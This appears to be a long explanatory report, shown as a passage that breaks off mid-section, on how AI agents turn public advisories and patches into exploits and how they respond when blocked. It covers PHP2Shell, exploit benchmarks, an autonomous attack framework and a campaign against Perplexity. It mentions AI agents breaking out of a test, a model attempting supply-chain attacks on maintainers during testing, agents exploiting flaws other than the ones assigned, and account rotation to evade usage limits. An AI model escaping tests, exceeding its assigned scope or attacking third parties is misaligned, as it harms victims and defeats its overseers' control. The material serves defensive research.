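# How AI agents use public vulnerability information to change their attacks after being blocked

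## Vulnerabilities, advisories, blocks and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets a person do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records or run commands on a company's server. Defenders mostly respond by repairing the flaw or blocking the activity that uses it. Either response slows the attacker, who has to find out why the method stopped working, read about other flaws and build a new method. Many attackers would rather look for an easier target.

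AI agents could make it much easier to change an attack after it is blocked. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. When an agent is blocked, it can search the enormous public literature on software flaws and try something else. Most of that literature exists for defenders, who can't do without it, so it matters what is disclosed, when, and to whom.

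### From private report to installed fix

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, divides the life of a vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, went through all these stages between 2024 and late 2026. They let an attacker run code on a server without a password. PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70% of websites.

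The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the flaw's early history. In 2024, a developer fixing a different problem, found by an outside audit, noticed the first signs of this more serious one. Nobody had a concrete way to exploit it. Every proposed fix had a serious drawback, the security team worked by consensus, and the work stalled and restarted for months. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif privately reported a way to run code on a server through the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further routes of attack two weeks later. When several teams find the same flaw within two weeks, it's reasonable to worry that an attacker could find it too.

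A private vulnerability report ideally goes only to the software's maintainers, who then have to check it. According to Daubois (2026) in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, a member of PHP's security team reads every report and tries to reproduce it before it gets a verdict. This takes a lot of the team's time. Between July and October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

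A confirmed flaw gets a CVE number, an identifier in a shared international catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Software suppliers can often assign numbers themselves. If a supplier can't or won't, MITRE, a US non-profit, will assign one, and finders sometimes get a number this way and give it to the supplier before anything is public. The CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*, a podcast episode, lists three states for a record: reserved, published and rejected. An outsider who finds a reserved number learns little more than that a flaw exists.

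The PHP project also gave its patch in advance to distributors, the companies that package PHP for their own users, on condition that they kept it secret until release day. That arrangement broke down about two days before release, when the two CVE numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of October 20. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory (a public notice about a vulnerability) from the security team of the EU institutions, shows that by that evening the public had the two numbers, a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, and the hour of the coming release, but no technical details.

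More leaked within hours. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its demonstration working against several targets, and that copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. Early on October 21, the distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix before the agreed time, so an attacker could study the fix while other users were still waiting. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploitation justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, answered that the reports didn't hold up. Amazon did record an attempt on October 17, four days before the patch, which slightly supports Lorenc's argument, but an attempt doesn't prove that anyone had a working exploit (a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw).

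The project moved its release forward by a day and published fixed versions and full advisories on October 21. Anyone could then read which versions had the flaw and what kind it was and, because PHP is open source, compare the old code with the new. WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) passed the warning on to site owners. In CERT/CC's table of who does what at each phase, the people who run the software receive a report only at the public stage, so they first learn of a flaw at the same time as potential attackers.

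The next step is a public proof of concept, a program that shows a flaw can be exploited. Defenders use these programs to test their systems, and attackers can use them as a starting point. Repositories said to contain one for PHP2Shell appeared almost at once, but Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) says their effectiveness varied, and the Foundation found no working exploit among those it checked on October 20. By Sunday, October 25, several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws.

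Installation is the slow part of patching. Operators spent release day trying to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package and how to tell whether they had it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Greig cites 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 had versions too old to receive any patch, and an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems might never get one. Mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the patches came out, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Even operators who had patched promptly needed to update again, because a November release corrected an incomplete PHP2Shell fix, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

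Until October 21, PHP2Shell was a zero-day, a vulnerability the vendor has not yet fixed. Since then it has been an n-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed and patched but is still present wherever nobody has installed the update. N-days can stay useful to attackers for years. In the first week of September 2026, decoy servers were still recording attempts to exploit flaws from 2017 and 2018, according to data displayed by Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard.

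### Why publish any of this

Defenders have far more flaws to deal with than they can fix at once. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by November 13, against about 48,000 in all of 2025 on another tracker's count. VulnCheck puts the share that anyone exploits at about 1.4%. To decide what to fix first, a team needs to know which versions have the flaw, how an attacker would reach it and whether attacks have started. Other companies need the details too. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how, after the PHP release, product vendors had to check whether their own equipment contained PHP, and security firms had to write detections.

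An attacker can use every one of those details. In *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee raised the possibility that attackers now find it more efficient to have AI tools compare patches, announcements and proofs of concept than to look for new zero-days.

The public catalogue also contains fake entries. Researchers at the software company JFrog found that 54 of 55 entries from a single code repository described flaws that an AI had made up, yet these entries had reached the US government's official database (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). An attacking or defending agent that relies on such an entry wastes effort on a flaw that doesn't exist.

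### Kinds of block

A block is any defensive act that makes an attack attempt fail. Blocks differ in how much the failure reveals to the attacker, whether a person or a program.

| Block | What the defender does | What the blocked party can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Removes the flaw from the software | Little from the failure itself, but the published fix shows where the flaw was |
| Filter | Rejects requests that resemble a known attack | Something recognised the request; the flaw behind the filter may still be there |
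| Rate limit | Caps how often one account or address may try | Usually the limit itself, in plain words; the pace was the problem, perhaps not the method |
| Refused permission | Denies an action to an account | The account works, and it lacks this particular right |
| Revoked credential | Cancels a password, key or session that used to work | Somebody may have noticed the intrusion |

Only the patch removes the flaw. The other blocks each close one way of reaching it, which may be all a defender can do until a fix is available. Much of what the blocked party learns comes from error messages that honest users also need. For example, customers who aren't told they have exceeded a limit will call the help desk. Defenders can make these messages vaguer, but that makes them less helpful to honest users.

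An attack attempt can fail without being blocked. The network may have dropped the connection, the target may never have run the software the attack was meant for, or the agent may have made a mistake in its command. An agent often can't tell which of these happened, and neither can someone reading the logs afterwards.

### How an agent differs from a scanner

Attackers have automated their work for decades, mostly with scanners. A scanner runs through a prewritten list of checks and records which ones succeed. A failed check usually doesn't change the next one. Some scanners choose different checks depending on an earlier result, but a person wrote each of those branches in advance.

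An agent feeds the result of each action back to its model, which decides what to do next. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes real attacks in which an actor with suspected links to China used Hexstrike against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. Hexstrike is an agentic framework, which is software that gives one or more agents tools, memory and a way to divide up tasks. A separate memory system kept an up-to-date record of the targets, and the agent switched between reconnaissance tools based on its own reasoning.

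Advisories are written in prose for people, so a scanner can't use a new one until a programmer has turned it into a check. A language model can read it directly, along with the patch and whatever researchers have written about either, and this is probably the most important difference here. Google also saw attackers experiment with a plug-in that gave a model knowledge distilled from more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports, so that it would examine code more like an experienced specialist.

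From the target's side, though, a model that changes its approach after a failed request can look the same as a program working through a list, because both send a different request next.

### What would count as adaptation

A case shows an agent using public vulnerability information to get past a defence only if there is a record that a defender blocked an attempt, that the agent then looked up public material, and that it changed its method because of what it found.

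It is hard to show that an agent changed its attack because of public vulnerability information. An agent that changes its method after a lookup might have done so anyway, and a model may already know an old advisory from its training and adapt without looking anything up. Defenders would still have good reason to care about such adaptation, but it doesn't show the effect of publishing. The best evidence is a full log of the agent's actions and reasoning, preferably alongside a second run in which the agent had no access to the material.

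None of Google's examples shows an agent using public vulnerability information to change its attack after being blocked. The Hexstrike agent switched tools, but Google describes neither a block nor a lookup of advisories. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVE entries and test proofs of concept. This material is public, but Google describes no block. Other actors cycled automatically through accounts to get round usage limits on AI services. Those limits are a block, but getting round them this way takes no knowledge of vulnerabilities. The attackers behind the PHP2Shell attempts that followed the patch may well have studied the fix, but nothing shows that a defender had first stopped them or that agents were doing the work.

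### How far to trust the evidence

Evidence about such cases comes from victims, from security vendors and from benchmarks.

Victims can report which block they put in place, when they did so, and what arrived afterwards. They rarely see the attacker's side, so their reports can establish the block and often the changed method, but victims can only guess whether the attacker looked up vulnerability information. Victims also have reputations to protect, and sometimes they want something from their readers. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the software and so is in a similar position to a victim, was unusually frank in calling its own delay "a structural failure". The same post also asks for support from the organisations that depend on PHP, and its complaint about Chainguard gives only one side of the dispute.

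Threat intelligence is what security companies publish about attackers they have observed. These companies can see attacks on many customers, which no single victim can, but they also sell protection and compete to be first with the news. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) noted that Sophos and Palo Alto Networks both announced successful exploitation during the PHP2Shell alarm and then retracted the claim. Definitions can mislead too. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed the flaws as under "active exploitation", a term that its rules apply to failed attempts as well as successful ones. Confirmation of successful attacks came only on October 27, in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026).

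Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, while Zero Day Clock shows 674 new listings in catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities for the same period. Zero Day Clock dates each vulnerability from its first listing rather than from when exploitation began, so an old vulnerability can appear as a new entry.

Google's evidence that attackers used AI differs between cases. When attackers used Google's own model, Google could see their prompts. In another case, it had only the attackers' code, and it inferred with "high confidence" that AI was involved because the code had a textbook style, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Those features are decent evidence that a model helped write the program, but they can't show that an agent ran the attack, let alone that one changed course after a failure.

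In a benchmark, researchers run a model on a set of test tasks and score the results. They can record every action the agent took and repeat a task with the public material withheld, so benchmarks are the only one of the three sources that can properly test whether a lookup caused the change of method. But benchmarks are less realistic, because the researchers usually know about the flaws already, the agent has often been told there is something to find, and in many tests no defender is watching or responding. A high score may partly reflect answers the model saw in training, while a low score may reflect weak tools or a model that newer ones have since surpassed.

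## From a published fix to a working attack

A patch protects the people who install it, but anyone can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version. Researchers automated part of that study long before language models could do it. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, observed that many patches add a check on a program's input, so an input that fails the check is a good candidate for triggering the flaw in the old version. Their system compared the old and new versions of five Microsoft programs and found such inputs, usually within minutes. They concluded that defenders should assume attackers could do the same, and that releasing a patch in stages gives an advantage to whoever receives it first.

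For years, real attackers were much slower than that. The 2008 method depended on a particular kind of patch, and for most patches a specialist still had to work backwards from the change to the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks to appear. The security company Mandiant studied 25 n-days in 2020 and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit. These delays gave defenders time to install updates.

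### What the public material contains

An advisory usually lists the product, the affected versions, the type of flaw and a severity score. An agent can use these details to work out whether a target is worth attacking. The advisory seldom identifies the faulty lines of code, and suppliers of closed-source software often publish only a sentence or two about the cause.

A code change narrows the search to a few lines or functions. If the software is open source, the agent can read those lines and any comments the maintainers left. If it isn't, the agent has to compare two compiled versions of the program, which lack most of the names and comments that make code readable. Maintainers also tend to publish a test with the fix to make sure the flaw doesn't come back, and running that test may be enough to trigger the flaw. Many of the triggering inputs for browser flaws in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark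 of exploit writing (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), came from such tests. Xiao and colleagues removed the tests from the Firefox patches they gave their models, presumably because the tests would have made the job too easy.

A working proof of concept contains an input that reaches the flaw, but many only crash the program. Attackers usually want to run commands or take data, and developing a crash into an attack that does either can be most of the work.

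An agent also needs a running copy of the vulnerable version to practise on, which can be hard to build. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) had to leave out flaws they couldn't reproduce because of missing dependencies, broken software containers or vague descriptions. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a framework in which a team of agents also sets up this copy. The exploit may then have to get past the general protections in operating systems and browsers. A real campaign also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and Xiao and colleagues point out that their measurements cover none of this.

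### How much a description helps

Fang and colleagues tested an agent on 15 known flaws in websites, Python packages and software for running containers, first with each flaw's CVE description and then without it. The agent used 91 lines of code to connect OpenAI's GPT-4 to a web browser, a terminal, web search and a few other tools.

In the most commonly quoted result, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws with the description and 7% without it. The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. There were only 15 flaws, so GPT-4 exploited 13 with the description and one without it. None of the nine other models or two open-source scanners tested exploited any of the flaws, although the scanners couldn't handle several of them at all.

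The description seems to have helped GPT-4 exploit the flaws as well as find them. Without it, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in a third of the cases, but it exploited only one of those. The agent could also search the web, and knowing the flaws' names may have led it to more detailed write-ups of some of them. If so, the description itself accounts for only part of the improvement. Memory is a less likely explanation, because eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those with the description.

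*CVE-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark, found a smaller gap. It tested three agent frameworks, using a 2024 version of GPT-4o, on 40 real flaws in web applications. The best result was 25% (about ten flaws) with a description and 13% (about five) without. The benefit of a description probably depends a lot on which flaws the researchers choose. A description adds little if the weak point is obvious once the agent looks at the website, but it may be essential if the weak point is buried among hundreds of pages and settings.

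These models are now very old, and newer ones are much better at turning a description into a crash. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, the agent gets a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, the leading models scored between 82% and 86% on CyberGym by June 2026. This suggests that an agent with a reasonable description can usually trigger a flaw in open-source software.

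Better models also have less need for vulnerability descriptions, because they can find flaws without help. But even a very capable agent saves effort by starting from a flaw that somebody else has found and confirmed.

### Patch to exploit in hours

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, produced the best measurement of how quickly a model can turn a patch into a working attack. They used two sets of real patches and switched off the models' safeguards.

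The first set was 18 security patches to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model received the code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the old and new versions. It had no internet access and didn't get the advisory or the original bug report. A model succeeded at the first stage if its input crashed the old version but not the new one.

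Claude Opus 4.5 managed this for 2 of the 18 patches, and its successor Opus 4.8 for 11. Claude Mythos Preview, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, managed it for 14. It produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes. It was also more consistent. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 attempts on every patch, Mythos Preview succeeded all 50 times on seven patches, while Opus 4.8 did so on one.

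At the second stage, the models had to turn those crashes into exploits that ran the attacker's code. Mythos Preview produced eight, the first in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, and no other model produced more than one. Each time is the fastest of three attempts, so a single attempt will probably take longer or fail.

The Firefox results are alarming partly because even a quick vendor like Mozilla leaves a gap between a fix appearing in its public source code and reaching users. For these 18 patches, the median gap was 19 days. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had the first exploit about 18 days before anyone could install the finished update. However, the exploits worked against the JavaScript component on its own. In the full browser, that component runs inside further protections, and an attacker would normally need another flaw to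 get past them.

The second set was 21 flaws in the core of Windows. This set was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The models had the old and new compiled programs, an automatic comparison of them, a partial reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short advisory. All 21 flaws became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview could crash the old version using 18 of them within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. With eight, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model gained full control.

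These Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account or a foothold on the machine. They are therefore especially relevant to an agent that has got in but finds its account lacks a permission it needs.

In its advisories, Microsoft rates how likely each flaw is to be exploited, and many companies use these ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Microsoft set these ratings with human attackers in mind, and the ratings could seriously mislead a defender facing an agent.

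Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without special expertise now needs only an afternoon to build exploits from a month of patches. Their data supports a somewhat weaker claim, since the model failed to produce a full exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows ones. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in environments that experienced researchers had built. Still, eight exploits from two months of Windows patches are plenty for an attacker, who doesn't need one for every patch.

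Models have also improved quickly at exploiting known flaws. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic asked models to exploit Firefox flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and the newer Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

### ExploitGym

ExploitGym is much larger than either of Anthropic's sets. Wang and colleagues collected 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the core of Linux. Academic researchers designed the set, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped run some of the tests.

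The agent starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't get the patch. This is roughly the position of an attacker who has found an advisory and a basic proof of concept. The agent has two hours and one attempt to run code it shouldn't be able to run, which it proves by reading a secret it couldn't otherwise access. Another model then reads the log to check that the agent got in through the assigned flaw.

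In the main test, Wang and colleagues turned off the general protections that modern systems use to make exploits fail. They then turned the protections back on and repeated every task an agent had solved.

| Model | Flaws exploited, of 898 | Still exploited with standard protections on | Estimated cost per exploit, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | Not published |
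| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $1,435 |

The last column divides the estimated cost of running each model on the whole benchmark by the number of flaws it exploited. A successful attempt by GPT-5.5 cost $23 on average, but an attacker usually can't tell which attempts will succeed and has to pay for the failures too.

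The best score, 157 of 898 (about 17%), probably understates what the models could do. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after the first two. Different models also solved different tasks, and all the runs together exploited 239 flaws. An attacker with access to several models could try each one. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 largely because it often classified a flaw as unexploitable early on and stopped.

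Mythos Preview's results may be slightly inflated. For most models, two different AI judges checked whether the agent had used the assigned flaw, but in Anthropic's runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, only Claude checked. When people reviewed a sample of 58 successes, they found that Claude had made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit of a different flaw.

The standard protections stopped most of the exploits, including all of those by the four weakest models. This helps defenders because these protections work even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. They were less effective against the best models, with 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits and 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 still working. GPT-5.5's main run cost about $1,500 for each of those 21 exploits.

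Agents often got in through a flaw other than the one they were assigned. Mythos Preview reached the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 90 out of 210. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched for another, sometimes by reading the source code. Wang and colleagues don't count these cases as successes, because they want to compare the models on the same flaws. But for a defender who has just fixed one flaw, these results are among the most worrying in the study, because an agent that starts with an advisory about that flaw may end up attacking another that has no advisory.

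### Scores since the first results

Later models score much higher, but the published scores can't all be compared directly. Wang and colleagues' result for GPT-5.5 in May works out at 13%. In June, Neowin reported 25.95% for the same model and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* then announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber had beaten GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. But in November, Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) listed GPT-5.6-Cyber at only 32.1%. That is lower than the 39.5% reported for the model it had beaten, so something about the test must have changed, perhaps the time limit or the tools.

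Comparisons within one announcement are safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran without the usual six-hour limit, which OpenAI found made little difference. The best Anthropic model on that list scored 30.4%. In November, Radar Digital reported 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, so the best model now exploits nearly half the flaws in the benchmark, up from about a sixth in May. Changes in the test explain some of that increase, but the gaps between models within each announcement are too large for those changes to explain all of it.

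ExploitGym is useful partly because models can still fail it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that several older security benchmarks were close to their maximum scores, which made the strongest models look more alike than they were. (OpenAI was also using ExploitGym when its agents broke out of a test in July 2026.)

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on another test, ExploitBench, which is close to the task of an attacker working from a published fix. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that ExploitBench provides known V8 flaws with their patches, the old and fixed programs, and debugging tools, and allows five attempts at each flaw.

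OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of these older flaws in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on this version. Part of the drop may be because the model remembered some of the older flaws, but the two tests are also scored differently. ExploitBench combines several levels of progress into one score, while the newer set counts only full control, which some of its flaws may not allow. The 39% is probably a better guide to what would happen in the weeks after a new patch. During this test, GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

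OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused to write proof-of-concept exploits. An ordinary attacker would have had to get past that refusal or use a weaker model without such limits.

### What an exploit costs

The cost of an exploit depends much more on the target than on the year. In 2024, Fang and colleagues paid an average of $3.52 per attempt, or $8.80 per successful exploit, for flaws that were mostly in web applications. They estimated that a human expert would cost $25. Two years later, with far better models, Xiao and colleagues paid about $2,000 for each full Windows exploit. GPT-4, the model Fang and colleagues used, would almost certainly have failed on those Windows flaws at any price, so the higher figure doesn't show that exploits have become more expensive.

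Finding a new flaw may not cost much more than exploiting a published one. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes a run in which agents found and confirmed 948 flaws in the core of Linux, and wrote patches for all of them. Each flaw would let an ordinary user take control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. It used a newer model and a different operating system, so the comparison with Anthropic's $2,000 is loose, but it suggests that public vulnerability information could matter less to attackers with the best models and a large budget. For everyone else, public information still removes the most uncertain part of the job, which is finding a flaw worth the effort.

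An attacker who has lost one way in could therefore spend a few thousand dollars and about a day on a recent patch, with a fair chance of getting a working exploit. A criminal group that expects a large ransom can easily afford this. Doing it separately for every small business would be too expensive, but an exploit for common software works on many targets, so the attacker pays for it only once.

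### Attackers who work from patches

Benchmarks can't show whether real attackers do any of this. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2026 that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous frameworks with several agents. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the clearest case of working from patches, a framework named exploit_agent.

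Google's analysts found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The framework was connected to several AI models, including some running on the operator's own machines. It continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each announced patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it, with no person approving any step. The configuration file contained a comment in Russian, and most of the apparent targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. In September, Google had written that it hadn't seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, so this was the first it had seen.

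Google had the framework itself, which is strong evidence that exploit_agent existed and ran. How well it worked is much less clear. Riley's account gives no success rate and no time from patch to exploit. The server held data stolen from victims, but some or all of it could have been taken with older methods, because the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely).

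The operator of exploit_agent treated every new patch as a source of new attacks, whether or not the patch had blocked one of its attacks, so this isn't a clear example of adapting after a block either. But an operator with such a system has little need for a separate plan for being blocked. If a site fixes one flaw, the next patch for another part of the site's software may reveal a new one to exploit.

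The timing is clearer in the PaperCut case. In late August 2026, before a fix existed, attackers were combining two flaws in PaperCut's software, which organisations use to manage their printers. After the flaws became public, independent researchers and the security company Huntress used language models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that the security company GreyNoise was tracking went on to hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attackers went from their first foothold to control of the whole Windows network within minutes.

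Defenders produced the one-day exploits, and the first attackers hadn't needed a disclosure at all, so this doesn't prove that attackers can now exploit a new disclosure within a day. GreyNoise's campaign is more relevant. The attackers there took at most four days if they started from the disclosure, but they may have had their exploits earlier. Riley reports only a belief that they used language models to build the exploits, and they could have copied an existing one, since other attackers were already using the flaws. Still, four days is less time than many organisations need to install an update on a server.

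Average times to exploit don't show how fast attackers can turn a patch into an attack either. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a Mandiant finding that the average has fallen to minus seven days, which means that exploitation now starts, on average, a week before the patch exists. This figure doesn't continue the trend that began with WannaCry's 59 days, because no attacker can study a patch before its release. The average is negative because it includes zero-days, some of which attackers may have used for months. A few of these can pull the average below zero even if attackers who work from patches still need days or weeks. To learn how fast those attackers have become, Mandiant would have to count n-days separately, as it did in 2020.

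### When most of the public exploits don't work

It took about four days after the patch for several experts to have working exploits for PHP2Shell, even though the code was open source, the fix was public and many security researchers were paying attention.

That's quick by the standards of 2020, but slow compared with Anthropic's measurements. The flaw was probably hard to exploit, since PHP's own maintainers hadn't managed it in about two years. Some people may also have succeeded earlier and kept quiet, as the firm Calif mostly did after August, and the best public models refuse this kind of work. Whatever the reason, benchmark times don't directly predict how long it will take to exploit a particular new flaw.

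Meanwhile, more and more supposed exploits were appearing online, and the PHP Foundation's early check had found none that worked. People publish broken exploits for attention, or because they have misunderstood the flaw. A language model can now write a broken exploit that looks convincing, with documentation, in a few minutes.

An agent that searched for help with PHP2Shell during those days would have found mostly programs that didn't work. If it tried one on a real server and nothing happened, it couldn't easily tell whether the program was broken or the server was patched. It could wrongly decide that the target was safe and move on, or waste hours trying to repair a program that was wrong from the start.

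An agent with its own test copy of the software can run each supposed exploit against the unpatched version and discard whatever fails, with little effort and without the target noticing. Unreliable public material therefore hinders such an agent much less than one that works directly on a live target, where failed attempts also leave traces in the logs.

False exploits can also distort statistics on the time from patch to exploit. For PHP2Shell, that time is about four days if an analyst counts only exploits that work, but zero or negative if the analyst counts the first repository that claimed to contain one. Automated trackers that count repositories without running the code will tend to report the shorter time.

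Bad material causes problems for defenders too. A security team has to examine each new claim in case it's real, and the retractions by Sophos and Palo Alto Networks show that even large security companies can get this wrong. An administrator who runs a broken exploit against an unpatched server and sees nothing happen may conclude that the server doesn't need the update.

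## What an agent does after an attempt is blocked

An agent whose exploit has just failed is in much the same position as that administrator: it has to guess why the attempt failed before it can choose what to do next. How well it does this depends on the model and on the software around the model, which controls what the agent can look back on and how it divides up the work.

### The failure loop

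After a failed attempt, the agent usually gets an error message, a refusal, an empty reply, or no response before the connection times out. The model infers the cause from this result. If permission was refused, for example, it may infer that it needs an account with more privileges.

The agent then stores its conclusion. In a short session, the model can reread everything it has done, but a campaign lasting days produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so a framework for long campaigns needs a separate record. If the record holds only summaries, an agent that picks up the work later may learn that a route is closed without seeing the error message that led to that conclusion.

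New ideas can come from the model's training, which includes much writing about security. They can also come from the record of this target, or from a new search of advisories, code and research. The agent, or a program that coordinates several agents, turns one idea into a task for an agent to carry out. If that attempt also fails, the process repeats.

Human attackers work this way too, but an agent can repeat the loop every few minutes, all night, and follow several ideas at once.

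### Five responses to a block

A blocked agent can repeat the attempt with some variation, change its account or address, change its method, change its target, or give up. Public vulnerability information helps with only some of these.

Variation is usually the response that takes the least effort. The agent keeps its method but rewrites the request, reorders the steps or guesses another file name. This can work against a filter that matches one form of an attack, but it shouldn't work against a control that checks what the request would reach, however the agent writes it.

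An agent can get past rate limits and bans by using another account or network address. This requires email addresses and proxies (computers that pass on someone else's traffic), but no knowledge of software flaws.

To change its method, the agent has to find a different weakness or another route to the same system. Public vulnerability information should matter most here, because the agent needs an idea it hasn't tried. The ExploitGym agents that switched to a different flaw changed their method this way, but they had the source code, which an attacker facing a company's private systems often doesn't.

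An agent can also keep its method and try it on another organisation. The block protects the defender who set it up, but the attack continues elsewhere. An advisory can help the agent choose its next target. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). For an attacker who relies on a known flaw, the obvious next target is another organisation that hasn't installed the update.

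Agents sometimes give up, and not always for good reasons, as Claude Opus 4.7 often did on ExploitGym. An operator may also stop the agent because the money has run out or another target looks better. In every case, the defender sees only that the requests have stopped, and can't be sure they won't start again.

### Two weeks at Perplexity

The best-documented attack by an agent that was repeatedly blocked targeted Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and an agent platform. Perplexity published its account on December 2, 2026. The attacker wanted credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets Amazon's customers use AI models from several companies. Anyone with such credentials can run those models at the victim's expense.

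Elgodjam (2026) reports in *Un agent autonome a tenté de pirater Perplexity pour dérober des identifiants* that the campaign lasted from October 24 to November 8. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that the attacker created a few disposable accounts in late October and explored at low volume. On November 2, the agent switched to fast sweeps, one of which sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, averaging about 60 a second and peaking above 200. Two more bursts followed the next day, of about 9,300 and 12,700 requests, each over 15 minutes.

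One of the agent's several lines of attack used Perplexity's link-fetching features, which retrieve web pages for users. In an attack called server-side request forgery, an attacker tricks a company's server into fetching an internal address instead, and the reply may contain credentials.

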